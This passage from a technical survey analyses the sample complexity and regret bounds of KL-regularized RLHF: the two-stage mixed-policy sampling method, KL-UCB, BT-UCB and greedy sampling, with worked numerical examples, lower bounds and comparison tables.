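The older argument overestimates the loss in this example because it bounds the errors under the two policies separately. With an underestimate of 0.2, the average error is -0.106 under the optimal policy and -0.086 under the learned one. These differ by 0.020, which is close to the true loss. The separate bounds add their sizes instead, which gives 0.192, and replacing each size with C times the average under the reference policy raises the total to 0.4.

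### Why comparisons are enough

If a constant is added to every reward for the same prompt, the learner cannot detect it from preference labels. The constant does not affect the variance in the loss formula, so not knowing it does not increase the learner's loss.

When a learner draws two responses independently from one policy, the expected squared error in its estimate of their reward gap is exactly twice the variance of Delta under that policy. If the learner predicts the labels on such pairs well, that variance is therefore small, and so is the loss.

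Zhao and colleagues prove the result first for numerical ratings and then for comparisons. The number of comparisons needed has the same form as the number of ratings, except that a factor of B^2 becomes e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. The factor changes because when one response almost always wins, it is hard to tell from comparisons how much higher its reward is. At B = 1, the factors are 1 for ratings and 2.7 for comparisons, but at B = 10 they are 100 and 22,000.

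### Two batches of comparisons

The variance in the formula is over responses from policies close to the optimal one, and at first the learner can sample only from the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues solve this with an algorithm that they call two-stage mixed-policy sampling:

1. Draw m prompts, sample two responses to each from the reference policy, and collect the labels.
2. Fit a reward to these labels by maximum likelihood and compute its Gibbs policy, the intermediate policy.
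3. Draw n new prompts, sample two responses to each from the intermediate policy, and collect the labels.
4. Fit the reward again to all m + n comparisons and output its Gibbs policy.

The algorithm has no exploration bonus and never searches for uncertain responses. The policy that collects data changes only once, which suits human labelling. The algorithm computes a Gibbs policy twice, both times using the policy-improvement oracle.

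The theorem requires batches of order

m = (D^2/beta^2) e^B log(N/delta),

n = (1/(beta epsilon)) e^B log(N/delta).

Here N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the learner's class, and the probability of failure is at most 6 delta. For linear rewards, log N is about d times a logarithm.

The first batch must be large enough to estimate the reward to within beta on every response the reference policy can give, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. With m comparisons, the average squared error on the reference policy's responses is about e^B log(N/delta)/m, and by the definition of D^2, the squared error on any single response is at most D^2 times as large. Setting this bound equal to beta^2 gives m of about D^2 e^B log(N/delta)/beta^2.

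An error of beta is small enough because rewards enter the Gibbs policy as exp(r/beta). If two rewards are each within beta of the truth, their exponents differ by at most 2, and the normalizing constants can add another factor of e^2. No response is therefore more than e^4, or about 55, times as likely under one Gibbs policy as under the other. So the intermediate policy covers the optimal policy, the final policy and every policy on the path between them, even if the reference policy covers them badly. A small average error on the intermediate policy's responses is then enough, and n comparisons achieve it without another factor of D^2.

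### Coverage added or multiplied

Coverage therefore enters the total as a separate term, D^2/beta^2, that does not grow as epsilon shrinks. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound under local coverage, in which C is the largest probability ratio within a KL ball of radius 2B/beta. That total is of order

(C/(beta epsilon)) e^B log(N/delta),

so coverage multiplies the whole count. The proof transfers the error from the reference policy's responses to the better policy's responses in one step, and every error can grow by a factor of C on the way. It still improves on the C^2/epsilon^2 that the same authors derive from the analysis of Song and colleagues. They leave open whether local coverage could also enter additively.

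The table compares the two bounds at beta = 0.1, with D^2 and C both set to 100 for illustration. It leaves out the common factor e^B log(N/delta) and the constants.

| Accuracy epsilon | First batch | Second batch | Two-stage total | Total under local coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 10,000,000 |

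At an accuracy of 0.01, almost all the labels go into the first batch. The second batch becomes larger only when epsilon is below beta/D^2, so with poor coverage the 1/(beta epsilon) rate appears only at very high accuracy. The first batch grows quickly as the penalty weakens, and would reach 250,000 labels at beta = 0.02. It is also large when the prompts have little in common, because D^2 is then large. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier analyses in their 2025 paper on logarithmic regret, and their criticism applies to this analysis too.

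A learner with only a fixed dataset cannot avoid multiplying the sample count by a coverage factor. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that in the worst case such a learner needs at least order C_opt log N/(beta epsilon) samples, where C_opt is the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy. They also gave a pessimistic offline algorithm, which lowers the estimated reward of responses with little data. It achieves a 1/(beta epsilon) rate and needs coverage of only the optimal policy. Both results also hold for comparison data. For penalties with stronger curvature than KL, such as chi-squared, the number of offline samples needed does not depend on coverage.

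The experiments in the 2024 paper are small simulations with five possible responses, prompts that are random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and a uniform reference policy. With two equal batches, the final policy came much closer to the optimum than one trained on the same number of comparisons from the reference policy alone. A uniform policy over five responses has good coverage, so the simulations do not test the method where the first batch would need many comparisons.

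### The lower bound

No algorithm can do much better than 1/(beta epsilon) at high accuracy. For beta below 1/4 and epsilon below 1/256, Zhao and colleagues construct problems on which every learner, however it explores, needs at least a constant times the smaller of

log N/(beta epsilon) and log N/epsilon^2

comparisons.

The construction has M equally likely prompts with two responses each. In each pair, one response has a reward c higher than the other, and the learner doesn't know which. Learning about one prompt gives no information about the rest. There are N = 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M. The reference policy gives both responses equally often.

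If the learner cannot tell which response is better, it can do no better on average than to give each half the time. The loss on that prompt is

beta log cosh(c/(2 beta)).

This quantity is about c^2/(8 beta) when c is much smaller than beta, and about c/2 when c is much larger. Telling the two responses apart takes on the order of 1/c^2 labels, since the better one wins only slightly more than half the time. The hardest problems for a given epsilon have a gap c just large enough for the quantity to reach epsilon. If that gap is much smaller than beta, c^2 is about 8 beta epsilon, so the number of labels is of order 1/(beta epsilon) per prompt. If it is much larger than beta, c is about 2 epsilon, so the number is of order 1/epsilon^2.

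The two expressions are equal when the target accuracy epsilon equals beta. Once epsilon falls below beta, the penalty reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of beta/epsilon, ignoring constants.

| KL coefficient | epsilon = 0.1 | epsilon = 0.01 | epsilon = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no saving | 10 times fewer | 100 times fewer |
| 0.01 | no saving | no saving | 10 times fewer |

In the proof, the switch happens at epsilon = beta/64, and for smaller epsilon the lower bound is M/(512 beta epsilon). With 1,000 prompts, beta = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.001, every learner needs at least about 20,000 comparisons on some problem of this kind. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds the same two regimes for bandits with K arms and directly observed rewards. There, the switch comes after about K/beta^2 rounds, when the average loss per round has fallen to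 about beta.

For fixed rewards and small enough epsilon, the size of the second batch matches the lower bound up to constants, but the size of the first does not, although Zhao and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as matching. In the hard problem, D^2 is of order M, so the first batch is larger than the second until epsilon falls below about beta/M, which is 0.0001 with 1,000 prompts and beta = 0.1.

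A very strong penalty can make data unnecessary. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy falls short of the optimum by at most 1/(8 beta), which is 0.025 at beta = 5. In the three-response example, the actual shortfall at beta = 5 is 0.015.

### Earlier fast rates under regularization

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues had obtained a 1/epsilon rate from regularization more than a year and a half earlier, in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023). They studied Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next state, and added a bonus for the randomness of the policy. Up to a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. The number of trajectories their algorithm needs is a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, divided by lambda times epsilon, where lambda is the weight of the bonus and corresponds to beta.

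Their proof uses the same curvature. With lambda = 1, it bounds the loss at each step by half the squared error of the worst-estimated action. Zhao and colleagues instead average the squared error over the policy's own responses, which allows coverage to add to the number of comparisons rather than multiply it. In the two-stage method, the worst error only has to fall to beta. If it had to fall to about sqrt(beta epsilon), the first batch would have to grow to D^2/(beta epsilon), and coverage would again multiply the number of comparisons.

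Tiapkin and colleagues also explain why a fast rate does not contradict the known lower bound of 1/epsilon^2 for maximizing reward alone. The policy that maximizes the regularized objective can earn less than the maximum reward, and reducing this shortfall to epsilon requires a regularization weight proportional to epsilon. In the bandit model, the Gibbs policy's shortfall can be as large as beta log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of choosing the best response. If p = e^-30, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most epsilon requires beta = epsilon/30, and 1/(beta epsilon) becomes 30/epsilon^2. The penalty therefore reduces the number of comparisons only for a developer who wants to maximize J at a fixed beta, rather than reward alone.

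A follow-up, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), used a policy that imitates an expert, instead of the uniform policy, as the reference for its KL penalty, and extended the fast rate to linear models. It also treated preference feedback with a procedure close to RLHF, which collects comparisons from the imitating policy, fits a reward by maximum likelihood, and optimizes that reward with the penalty. About 1/epsilon comparisons are again enough, but the theorem assumes that the expert is within epsilon/15 of the best policy and that the learner has about 1/epsilon demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 result needs no such expert and includes a lower bound that depends on beta.

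*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) credits Tiapkin and colleagues with the pioneering result. It also proves a 1/epsilon rate for the forward KL divergence, from the reference policy to the learned one, so the fast rate is not limited to the reverse KL penalty in J.

The 2024 paper left open whether the sharp rate extends to problems with many steps. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, settled this for the case where the learner knows the rewards and can sample the outcome of any action in any state. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, the learner needs K H^3/(epsilon x max(epsilon, beta)) samples at high accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, so the rate again changes at epsilon = beta. The leading term of the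 loss is again 1/(2 beta) times a variance, here that of the estimated long-run values of the actions. In simulations with H = 40, the loss fell as one over the square root of the number of samples until the learner had about H^3/beta^2 samples per state-action pair, then as one over the number of samples.

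## 2025 to 2026: Regret that grows only logarithmically

The two-stage method of 2024 needs a first batch of comparisons that grows with the coverage coefficient D^2 and can be enormous. In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed the coverage term with an algorithm called KL-UCB. Its regularized regret after T rounds is at most of order

(1/beta) d log(NT),

where d is now the eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions in the learner's class. The 2023 analysis by Xiong and colleagues gave a bound that grows with the square root of T.

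### How KL-UCB works

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", a classic bandit strategy that scores each option by the highest value the data still allow. KL-UCB applies this idea to rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, it takes the following steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample one response from the current policy.
2. Receive a numerical rating, equal to the true reward plus noise.
3. Fit a reward function to all the ratings so far by least squares.
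4. Add an exploration bonus b = min(1, w U) to the estimate for every response, where U is the uncertainty about that response and w grows like the square root of log(NT).
5. Use the Gibbs policy of the estimate plus the bonus in the next round.

U has the same form as for comparisons, except that it measures disagreement about one response's reward instead of a reward gap. The factor w makes the bonus large enough that, with high probability, the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward and exceeds it by at most 2b, for every prompt, response and round.

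The algorithm is hard to run on a language model. It needs the policy-improvement oracle and an explicit value of U for every response, which the methods of May 2024 were designed to avoid.

### The proof in four moves

Write r_t for the optimistic reward in round t (the estimate plus the bonus), Delta = r_t - r for its excess over the true reward, and Z(r) for the normalizing constant of the Gibbs policy for r. The proof starts from an exact equation for one prompt:

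J(pi_opt) - J(pi_t) = beta log Z(r) - beta log Z(r_t) + E_pi_t[Delta].

Since r_t is never below r, the first two terms sum to at most zero. Older proofs in effect drop them, which bounds the loss by the average of 2b.

The second move keeps those terms and differentiates the gap. If R is any guess at the reward, raising R(a) for a single response a changes the gap at the rate

(1/beta) pi_R(a) [ (R(a) - r(a)) - E_pi_R(R - r) ].

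All these rates are zero when R equals r, which is why small errors cause little regret, as in the 2024 argument. The mean value theorem then bounds the gap by 1/beta times the average of Delta^2 under some Gibbs policy between the optimal policy and pi_t.

The learner has no samples from that intermediate policy, so the third move replaces it with pi_t. Moving from the optimal policy towards pi_t shifts probability to the responses with the largest Delta. As long as Delta is never negative, the average of Delta^2 can only rise along the way, and it is largest at pi_t itself. Therefore

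J(pi_opt) - J(pi_t) <= (1/beta) E_pi_t[Delta^2].

The right-hand side concerns only responses from the policy that the learner is actually using, so the proof needs no coverage assumption.

This inequality can fail without optimism. In the three-response example with beta = 0.1, suppose the learner underestimates the third reward by 0.9. It then gives that response only 1.2% of the time and loses 0.447 in value, but the right-hand side is 0.097. If the learner instead overestimates the first reward by 0.9, it loses 0.364 and the right-hand side is 3.86, so the inequality holds. The learner gives the overrated response 48% of the time, so the ratings soon correct the mistake.

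The last move adds up the rounds. Since Delta is at most 2b, the regret is at most

(4/beta) x (sum of b^2) <= (4 w^2/beta) x (sum of squared uncertainties, each capped at 1).

The eluder dimension limits the last sum to d, and w^2 is of order log(NT), which gives the bound.

The difficulty in this step is that the regret involves the average uncertainty over responses the policy might give, while the eluder dimension limits the uncertainty of the responses it did give. Zhao and colleagues treat the conversion from one to the other as standard, but *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that a routine concentration inequality would add a term of order square root of T and destroy the logarithmic rate. That paper gives a finer argument for a finite set of unrelated responses, and Wang and colleagues give a short one for general reward classes.

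### Adding up errors or their squares

Suppose a learner rates the same response over and over. After n ratings, its error is about 1/sqrt(n). If each round costs as much as the error, the total after T rounds is

1 + 1/sqrt(2) + ... + 1/sqrt(T), or about 2 sqrt(T).

If each round costs as much as the squared error, the total is

1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T, or about log T + 0.58.

After 10,000 rounds, the first total is about 199 and the second is 9.8. After a million rounds, they are 1,999 and 14.4.

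The old and new proofs for general reward classes differ in the same way. The squared uncertainties add up to at most d in both, but the older proofs add the uncertainties themselves, and that sum can reach the square root of dT. Wang and colleagues prove that KL-UCB also satisfies a square-root bound that does not depend on beta. Its regret is therefore at most the smaller of the two bounds, and the developer doesn't have to know in advance which one is smaller.

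Logarithmic regret is also possible in ordinary bandits, but those bounds depend on the gap in reward between the best option and the others, and they become useless when the gap is tiny. The bound for KL-UCB holds however close the rewards are.

For many reward classes, the bound grows slightly faster than log T, because d and log N can also grow with log T. With K unrelated responses to one prompt, for example, it becomes (K^2/beta) log^2 T.

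Averaging KL-UCB's policies over rounds turns its regret bound into a sample complexity of about d log N/(beta epsilon). The two-stage method needs about (D^2/beta^2 + 1/(beta epsilon)) log N samples, leaving out its factor for the reward range. With beta = 0.1, epsilon = 0.001 and D^2 = d = 100, the two-stage method needs about 20,000 log N samples and KL-UCB needs about a million log N. If D^2 is a million instead, the two-stage method needs about 100 million log N. KL-UCB is therefore the better choice only when the starting model covers the rewards badly. It also has to update its policy after every rating, while the two-stage method changes its sampling policy once.

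### BT-UCB, a version for comparisons

The KL-UCB theorem covers numerical ratings. Zhao and colleagues say only in a remark that the results "can be readily extended" to preference feedback. They chose ratings because newer uses of the method, such as training models to reason, often have an absolute score, like whether an answer is correct.

A direct translation runs into a problem. Because comparisons reveal only reward gaps, the learner has no natural bonus to add to each response. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues gave an algorithm, BT-UCB, that puts the exploration into the choice of opponent:

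1. Fit a reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample the first response from the Gibbs policy of this estimate, with no bonus.
3. Search all possible responses for the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, and use it as the second response.
4. Collect the label.

Up to logarithmic factors, including log N, the regularized regret is at most the smaller of

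d/beta and the square root of dT,

where d is the eluder dimension for comparisons.

The proof bounds the learner's loss without using optimism. Suppose that, for one prompt, the error in the estimated reward ranges from a to b across responses. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random quantities, limits the loss to (b - a)^2/(8 beta), whatever the policy. The error for the first response lies between a and b, so there is some opponent for which the estimated difference in reward is wrong by at least (b - a)/2. The algorithm chooses the opponent with the greatest uncertainty, which limits how large that error can be, and the eluder dimension again limits the sum over rounds.

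The regret counts only the first response, although labellers have to read both. Xiong and colleagues required their enhancer to stay close to the main agent, but BT-UCB puts no such limit on the second response, which could be gibberish if the learner is unsure how people would judge it. A policy that always gave a response with reference probability e^-100 would incur a KL penalty of 10 at beta = 0.1, ten times the whole range of rewards, but the regret would omit this penalty if the policy chose only the second response.

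Step 3 is also infeasible for a language model, since it requires a search over about 10^470 responses. And the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1. The proof divides by the slope of the logistic curve, so a wider range would bring back the exponential factor in the 2023 and 2024 bounds.

### Decisions with several steps

Zhao and colleagues also extend KL-UCB to tasks with H steps, such as conversations, in which each action affects the next situation. The objective then includes a KL penalty at every step.

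The algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action, working back from the last step to the first and adding a bonus at every step. It then follows the Gibbs policy of these optimistic values. The regret is at most of order

(H^2/beta) d log(NTH),

where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the H steps and N counts the possible combinations of value functions and bonuses.

To prove this, Zhao and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the learned one, one step at a time. Each replacement changes one decision, so the bandit inequality applies, with long-run values in place of rewards. An error in a long-run value combines the errors at that step and all later ones. Squaring these combined errors and adding them over the steps produces the factor H^2.

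With ten steps of equal difficulty, the bound is about a thousand times the single-step bound, because d also grows tenfold. Zhao and colleagues leave the dependence on H to future work. Their theorem also assumes that if the learner takes any value function it might estimate for one step and computes the values this implies for the step before, the result is in the learner's function class.

### Nearly exact rates for K responses

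The simplest version of the problem has one prompt, K unrelated responses and numerical ratings. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (March 2026, published at ICML 2026) gives upper and lower bounds for it that almost match. Its version of KL-UCB uses the average rating of each response plus a bonus of

square root of [2 log(TK/delta) / n],

where n is the number of ratings for that response and delta sets the probability that the guarantee fails. It then clips the total to lie between 0 and 1.

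| Penalty | Upper bound for KL-UCB | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: beta at least sqrt(K/T) | (K/beta) log^2 T | (K/beta) log(beta^2 T/K) |
| Weak: beta at most sqrt(K/T) | sqrt(K T log T) | sqrt(K T) |

The table leaves out constants and some logarithms of K. The upper bound for a strong penalty improves on the general theorem by a factor of K. It still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of log T. The paper conjectures that this gap arises mainly because the guarantee must hold with high probability rather than on average.

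The lower bound for a strong penalty uses a reference policy that gives all K responses equally often. Half of the responses have a known reward, and each of the others has a reward slightly above or below 1/2. By round t, a typical response has received about t/K ratings, so the learner cannot reliably tell which side of 1/2 its reward is on if the gap is smaller than about sqrt(K/t). With gaps of about this size, the learner will be wrong about a constant fraction of the responses. A strong penalty keeps every sensible policy close to uniform, so each mistake adds about (K/t)/(beta K) = 1/(beta t) to the loss. With about K mistakes, the loss in round t is about K/(beta t), and the sum over rounds grows logarithmically.

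The argument so far uses a different set of rewards for each round, but the learner faces a single problem. The proof fixes this by drawing the unknown rewards from a continuous range. At every stage of learning, that range contains pairs of rewards that are still too close for the learner to tell apart.

### When the logarithm takes over

The loss formula K/(beta t) applies only once the typical error, sqrt(K/t), has fallen below beta. Before that, the penalty is too weak to matter and the loss per round is about sqrt(K/t), as in an ordinary bandit. The two rates meet at

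T = K/beta^2.

The switch comes after about 100 rounds per response at beta = 0.1 and about 10,000 per response at beta = 0.01. With ten responses, that is about 1,000 and 100,000 rounds, respectively.

The benefit grows slowly after the switch. The table gives estimates of total regret for K = 10, which sum the smaller of the two losses in each round and omit the theorems' constants and extra logarithms.

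| Rounds | No penalty | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 660 |
| 10,000,000 | 20,000 | 6,600 | 1,120 |

Simulations in the same paper show this gradual change. The simulations ran KL-UCB on four responses for a million rounds and recorded the worst regret over a range of reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like the square root of T after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed over time, and stronger penalties slowed it more. The formula predicts a switch after about 100 rounds for the strongest penalty tested, beta = 0.2, and after a million for the weakest, beta = 0.002.

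Language models have too many possible responses to treat each one separately, so the bounds for general reward classes are more relevant. For BT-UCB, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two after about d log N/beta^2 rounds. With linear rewards and 100 features, this is roughly 100^2/beta^2, or a million comparisons at beta = 0.1 and 100 million at beta = 0.01. The larger figure is about 70 times the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

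Zhao and colleagues write that their result agrees with the efficiency of RLHF in practice, where large models improve substantially with only tens of thousands of samples. The crossover makes this connection doubtful, because with 50,000 samples and beta = 0.1, the logarithmic bound is the smaller one only if the reward depends on fewer than about 22 features. Upper bounds can be loose, so a real learner might switch to logarithmic regret earlier, but the theorem does not show that it would.

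### Low regret without the best response

Regularized regret compares the learner with the best policy under the penalty, whose average reward may be much lower than the highest possible. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, the optimal policy has an average reward of 0.675, while always giving the third response would yield 1. A learner that used the optimal policy from the start would have no regularized regret, but its ordinary regret, which counts reward alone, would be 3,250 over 10,000 rounds. At beta = 0.1, ordinary regret would be about 50 over the same period, but it would still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

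A developer who cares only about reward can lower beta as the planned number of rounds increases. The penalty costs at most beta log(1/p) of reward per round, where p is the reference probability of the best response, so ordinary regret is at most about

K/beta + T beta log(1/p),

leaving out the other logarithms. Setting beta = sqrt(K/T) balances the two terms, apart from log(1/p), and returns the square root of KT. That value of beta is exactly the point where the logarithmic rate stops applying.

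A learner can have low regret and still earn little reward, especially when the best response is rare under the reference policy. Take the earlier example of a response with reward 1 and reference probability e^-30, where all other rewards are 0. At beta = 0.1, even the optimal policy gives this response with probability at most e^-20, or about 2 in a billion. Over a million rounds, the optimal policy has about a 0.2% chance of giving it even once. A learner that never gives it loses only about 2 x 10^-10 in regularized value per round.

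When beta falls below about 1/30, the response is worth giving despite the penalty. At beta = 0.02, each round that misses it adds 0.4 to the regret, so under a regret bound of (1/beta) d log(NT), the learner can miss it in at most about 125 d log(NT) rounds, up to a constant. KL-UCB can meet this bound because its bonus applies to every possible response, however rarely the starting model gives it.

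## 2025 to 2026: Learning without an exploration bonus

KL-UCB adds a bonus to every response's estimated reward, and BT-UCB searches all possible responses for the most uncertain opponent. Neither step is feasible for a language model. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that a learner can skip deliberate exploration and still have logarithmic regret. However, their bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens and is enormous at the penalties developers typically use.

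### Greedy sampling

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Collect the label.
3. Refit the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Use the Gibbs policy of the new estimate in the next round.

This is greedy sampling, in which the learner acts as if its current estimate were correct. It still needs the policy-improvement oracle for the last step, but it never has to compute uncertainty.

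Without a KL penalty, a greedy learner, which always picks the response with the highest average rating so far, can keep choosing a worse response. Suppose ratings are 0 or 1, and one response earns a 1 in 60% of cases and another in 50%. The learner tries each once. With probability 0.2, the better response gets a 0 and the worse one a 1. The worse response then always has the higher average, so the learner never tries the better one again.

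A Gibbs policy tries the better response again. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and the worse one's average settles at 0.5, the learner gives the better response 27% of the time at beta = 0.5, so it soon corrects the mistake. At beta = 0.1 it gives the better response about once in 150 rounds, and at beta = 0.02 about once in 72 billion rounds.

For Bradley-Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1, the regularized regret is at most of order

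(1/beta) e^(2/beta) d log(NT),

where d is the eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions in the learner's class. The theorem in the paper has the smaller factor e^(1/beta), because it focuses on how regret grows with T. Wang and colleagues traced the full factor through the proof. At beta = 0.1, it is about 220,000 times the one in the theorem.

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism in a small simulation with beta = 1 and six possible responses. Each prompt and response was a list of five numbers. The optimistic learner added 0.3 or 0.5 times the uncertainty to each estimated reward. Over five repeats, regret grew at a similar rate for all methods, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. Greedy sampling also converged at beta = 0.5 and 0.33. These penalties are all strong, with e^(2/beta) between 7.4 and about 400, so the simulation does not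 test the range in which the theorem predicts trouble.

### Replacing the eluder dimension with log T

In the paper that introduced BT-UCB, Wang and colleagues also proved a bound for greedy sampling that does not contain the eluder dimension. The proof has three steps.

The first is the familiar bound on the loss by a squared error. Let Delta_t be the error in the reward estimate that the learner uses in round t. Let S_t be the average of

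[Delta_t(x, a1) - Delta_t(x, a2)]^2,

where a2 comes from the reference policy and a1 from a Gibbs policy whose reward lies between the true one and the estimate. The loss in round t is then at most S_t/beta.

The learner has no samples from that intermediate policy, so the second step relates it to the policies that produced data. Every Gibbs policy is within a factor of e^(1/beta) of the reference policy, so any two are within a factor of e^(2/beta) of each other. Therefore, S_t is at most e^(2/beta) times the current estimate's average squared error on pairs from any earlier round.

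This factor is often loose. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, it is 54.6. The reference policy gives the third response 20% of the time, and a Gibbs policy can give it only between 3.3% and 64.9% of the time, a ratio of 19.8.

The third step averages over the past. With probability at least 1 - delta, the current estimate's average squared errors on the pairs from all t - 1 earlier rounds add up to at most

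L = 24 e^2 log(2NT^3/delta).

The mean of those errors is therefore at most L/(t - 1), and

S_t <= e^(2/beta) L/(t - 1).

Summing 1/(t - 1) over the rounds gives about log T, so the regret is at most of order

(1/beta) e^(2/beta) log T log(NT/delta).

The eluder dimension describes the worst possible sequence of prompts and responses. Here the prompts arrive independently and the learner's policies all resemble one another, so past comparisons are representative of the next one.

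The bound still depends on the size of the reward class through log N, and some such dependence is unavoidable. With one prompt and K unrelated responses, log N is about K times a logarithm. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that every algorithm in this setting needs at least about K/(beta epsilon) ratings when the penalty is strong.

### When the optimistic bound is smaller

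If we leave out the logarithmic factors that both bounds share, BT-UCB's logarithmic bound is d/beta, so the greedy bound is smaller when e^(2/beta) log T is less than d. The table shows how large d must be for this to hold after a million rounds.

| KL coefficient | e^(2/beta) | Eluder dimension above which the greedy bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 300,000 |
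| 0.1 | 4.9 x 10^8 | 6.7 x 10^9 |
| 0.02 | 2.7 x 10^43 | 3.7 x 10^44 |

With linear rewards, the eluder dimension is about the number of features times log T, so the two logarithms cancel. The greedy bound is then smaller when there are more than e^(2/beta) features. With 4,096 features, beta must be above about 0.24, but Xiong and colleagues used 0.1 in their language-model experiments.

As the penalty weakens further, the greedy bound keeps growing, while BT-UCB still has its bound of the square root of dT, which does not depend on beta.

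The constants are also large. With 1,000 reward functions, a 5% chance of failure and beta = 1, the greedy bound takes about 11 million comparisons to fall below T/8, an upper limit on the regret of a learner that never trains. With beta = 0.1 instead, that limit is T, and the greedy bound takes about 4 x 10^15 comparisons to fall below it. Real learners may do far better than these upper limits.

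Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with numerical ratings, three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at values of beta from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties. Under weak penalties, greedy sampling could keep choosing poor responses, and KL-UCB had lower regret.

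The direction matches the theory, but the theory predicts that greedy sampling loses its advantage at a larger beta. With only nine prompt-response pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 62 (taking lambda = 1), so the bound for greedy sampling is the larger one once beta falls below about 1. Since greedy sampling kept its lead under moderate penalties, the exponential factor probably overstates the harm from greedy sampling on this problem.

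At beta = 1, this simulation favoured greedy sampling, while the one by Wu and colleagues slightly favoured optimism. The size of the bonus may explain the difference, because a bonus large enough for the proof can make a learner explore much more than it needs to. The version of KL-UCB in the later paper's appendix multiplies the uncertainty by about 15 for a problem of this size (again with a 5% chance of failure), compared with 0.3 or 0.5 in the earlier simulation.

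### Consistency with the online DPO counterexample

Logarithmic regret without a bonus is compatible with the 2024 counterexample of Xie and colleagues, in which online DPO fails for exponentially many rounds, because both results allow regret that is exponential in 1/beta. At beta = 0.01, the failure in the counterexample adds about 17,000 to the regret, far below the greedy bound of more than 10^86. Logarithmic growth in T does not determine how long the learner takes to find a good response.

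Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, while greedy sampling draws one from the reference policy. This difference doesn't matter in the counterexample, because the current policy is the reference policy until a comparison shows that another policy is better. Greedy sampling would fail for just as long if it broke ties in the same way.

The exponential comes from responses that are rare under the reference policy but common under the optimal one. Suppose beta = 0.1, one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good response with probability e^-9, or about once in 8,100 samples. The optimal policy gives it 73% of the time, and the reference policy falls 0.13 short of the optimum on the KL-regularized objective. At two samples per round, a learner that keeps using the reference policy takes about 4,000 rounds to see the good response,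 which adds about 530 to its regret.

Responses with a reference probability much lower than about e^(-1/beta) are not worth finding. This threshold is one in 22,000 at beta = 0.1 and one in 5 x 10^21 at beta = 0.02.

This suggests that the right factor is e^(1/beta), not e^(2/beta), and a small change to the proof confirms it for Bradley-Terry comparisons. Every pair includes a response from the reference policy, so a small error on past pairs also means a small variance of Delta_t under the reference policy, at most L/(t - 1). The intermediate policy gives any response at most e^(1/beta) times as often as the reference policy does. The loss in round t is therefore at most

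(1/beta) e^(1/beta) L/(t - 1).

At beta = 0.1, this replaces a factor of 4.9 x 10^8 with one of 22,000.

The argument would work equally well if both responses in every pair came from the reference policy. The guarantee therefore rests on the starting model's own randomness and gives no credit to the better responses that an improving policy produces. An offline theorem by Wu and colleagues points the same way. A greedy learner with a fixed dataset needs about

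(1/beta) e^(2/beta) C log N/epsilon

comparisons, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from the reference policy. C is 1 if all the responses came from that policy. Neither theorem shows that collecting new comparisons during training helps.

### Worst cases and easier problems

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is fundamental. The rare-response example shows that it is in the worst case, at least for a learner that keeps the reference policy until the labels favour another policy, but many problems are easier.

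One reason is that the starting model may already be good. The optimal policy gives any response at most e^(1/beta) times as often as the starting model does, and this limit falls to exp((1 - m)/beta) if the starting model's average reward on the prompt is m. At beta = 0.1, the lower limit is 7.4 when m = 0.8 and about 8,100 when m = 0.1. The model therefore needs little exploration on prompts it usually answers well, but can need a lot on prompts it nearly always gets wrong.

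Labels on common responses can also reveal the reward of a rare one. When they do, the coverage coefficient D^2 from the 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues is small. By its definition, greedy sampling also satisfies

loss in round t <= (1/beta) D^2 L/(t - 1),

which has no exponential factor. In the earlier example with a single feature, D^2 was at most 9 even though one response had a reference probability of e^-30. In the online DPO counterexample, by contrast, labels on the common response reveal nothing about the rare one, and D^2 is itself exponential in 1/beta.

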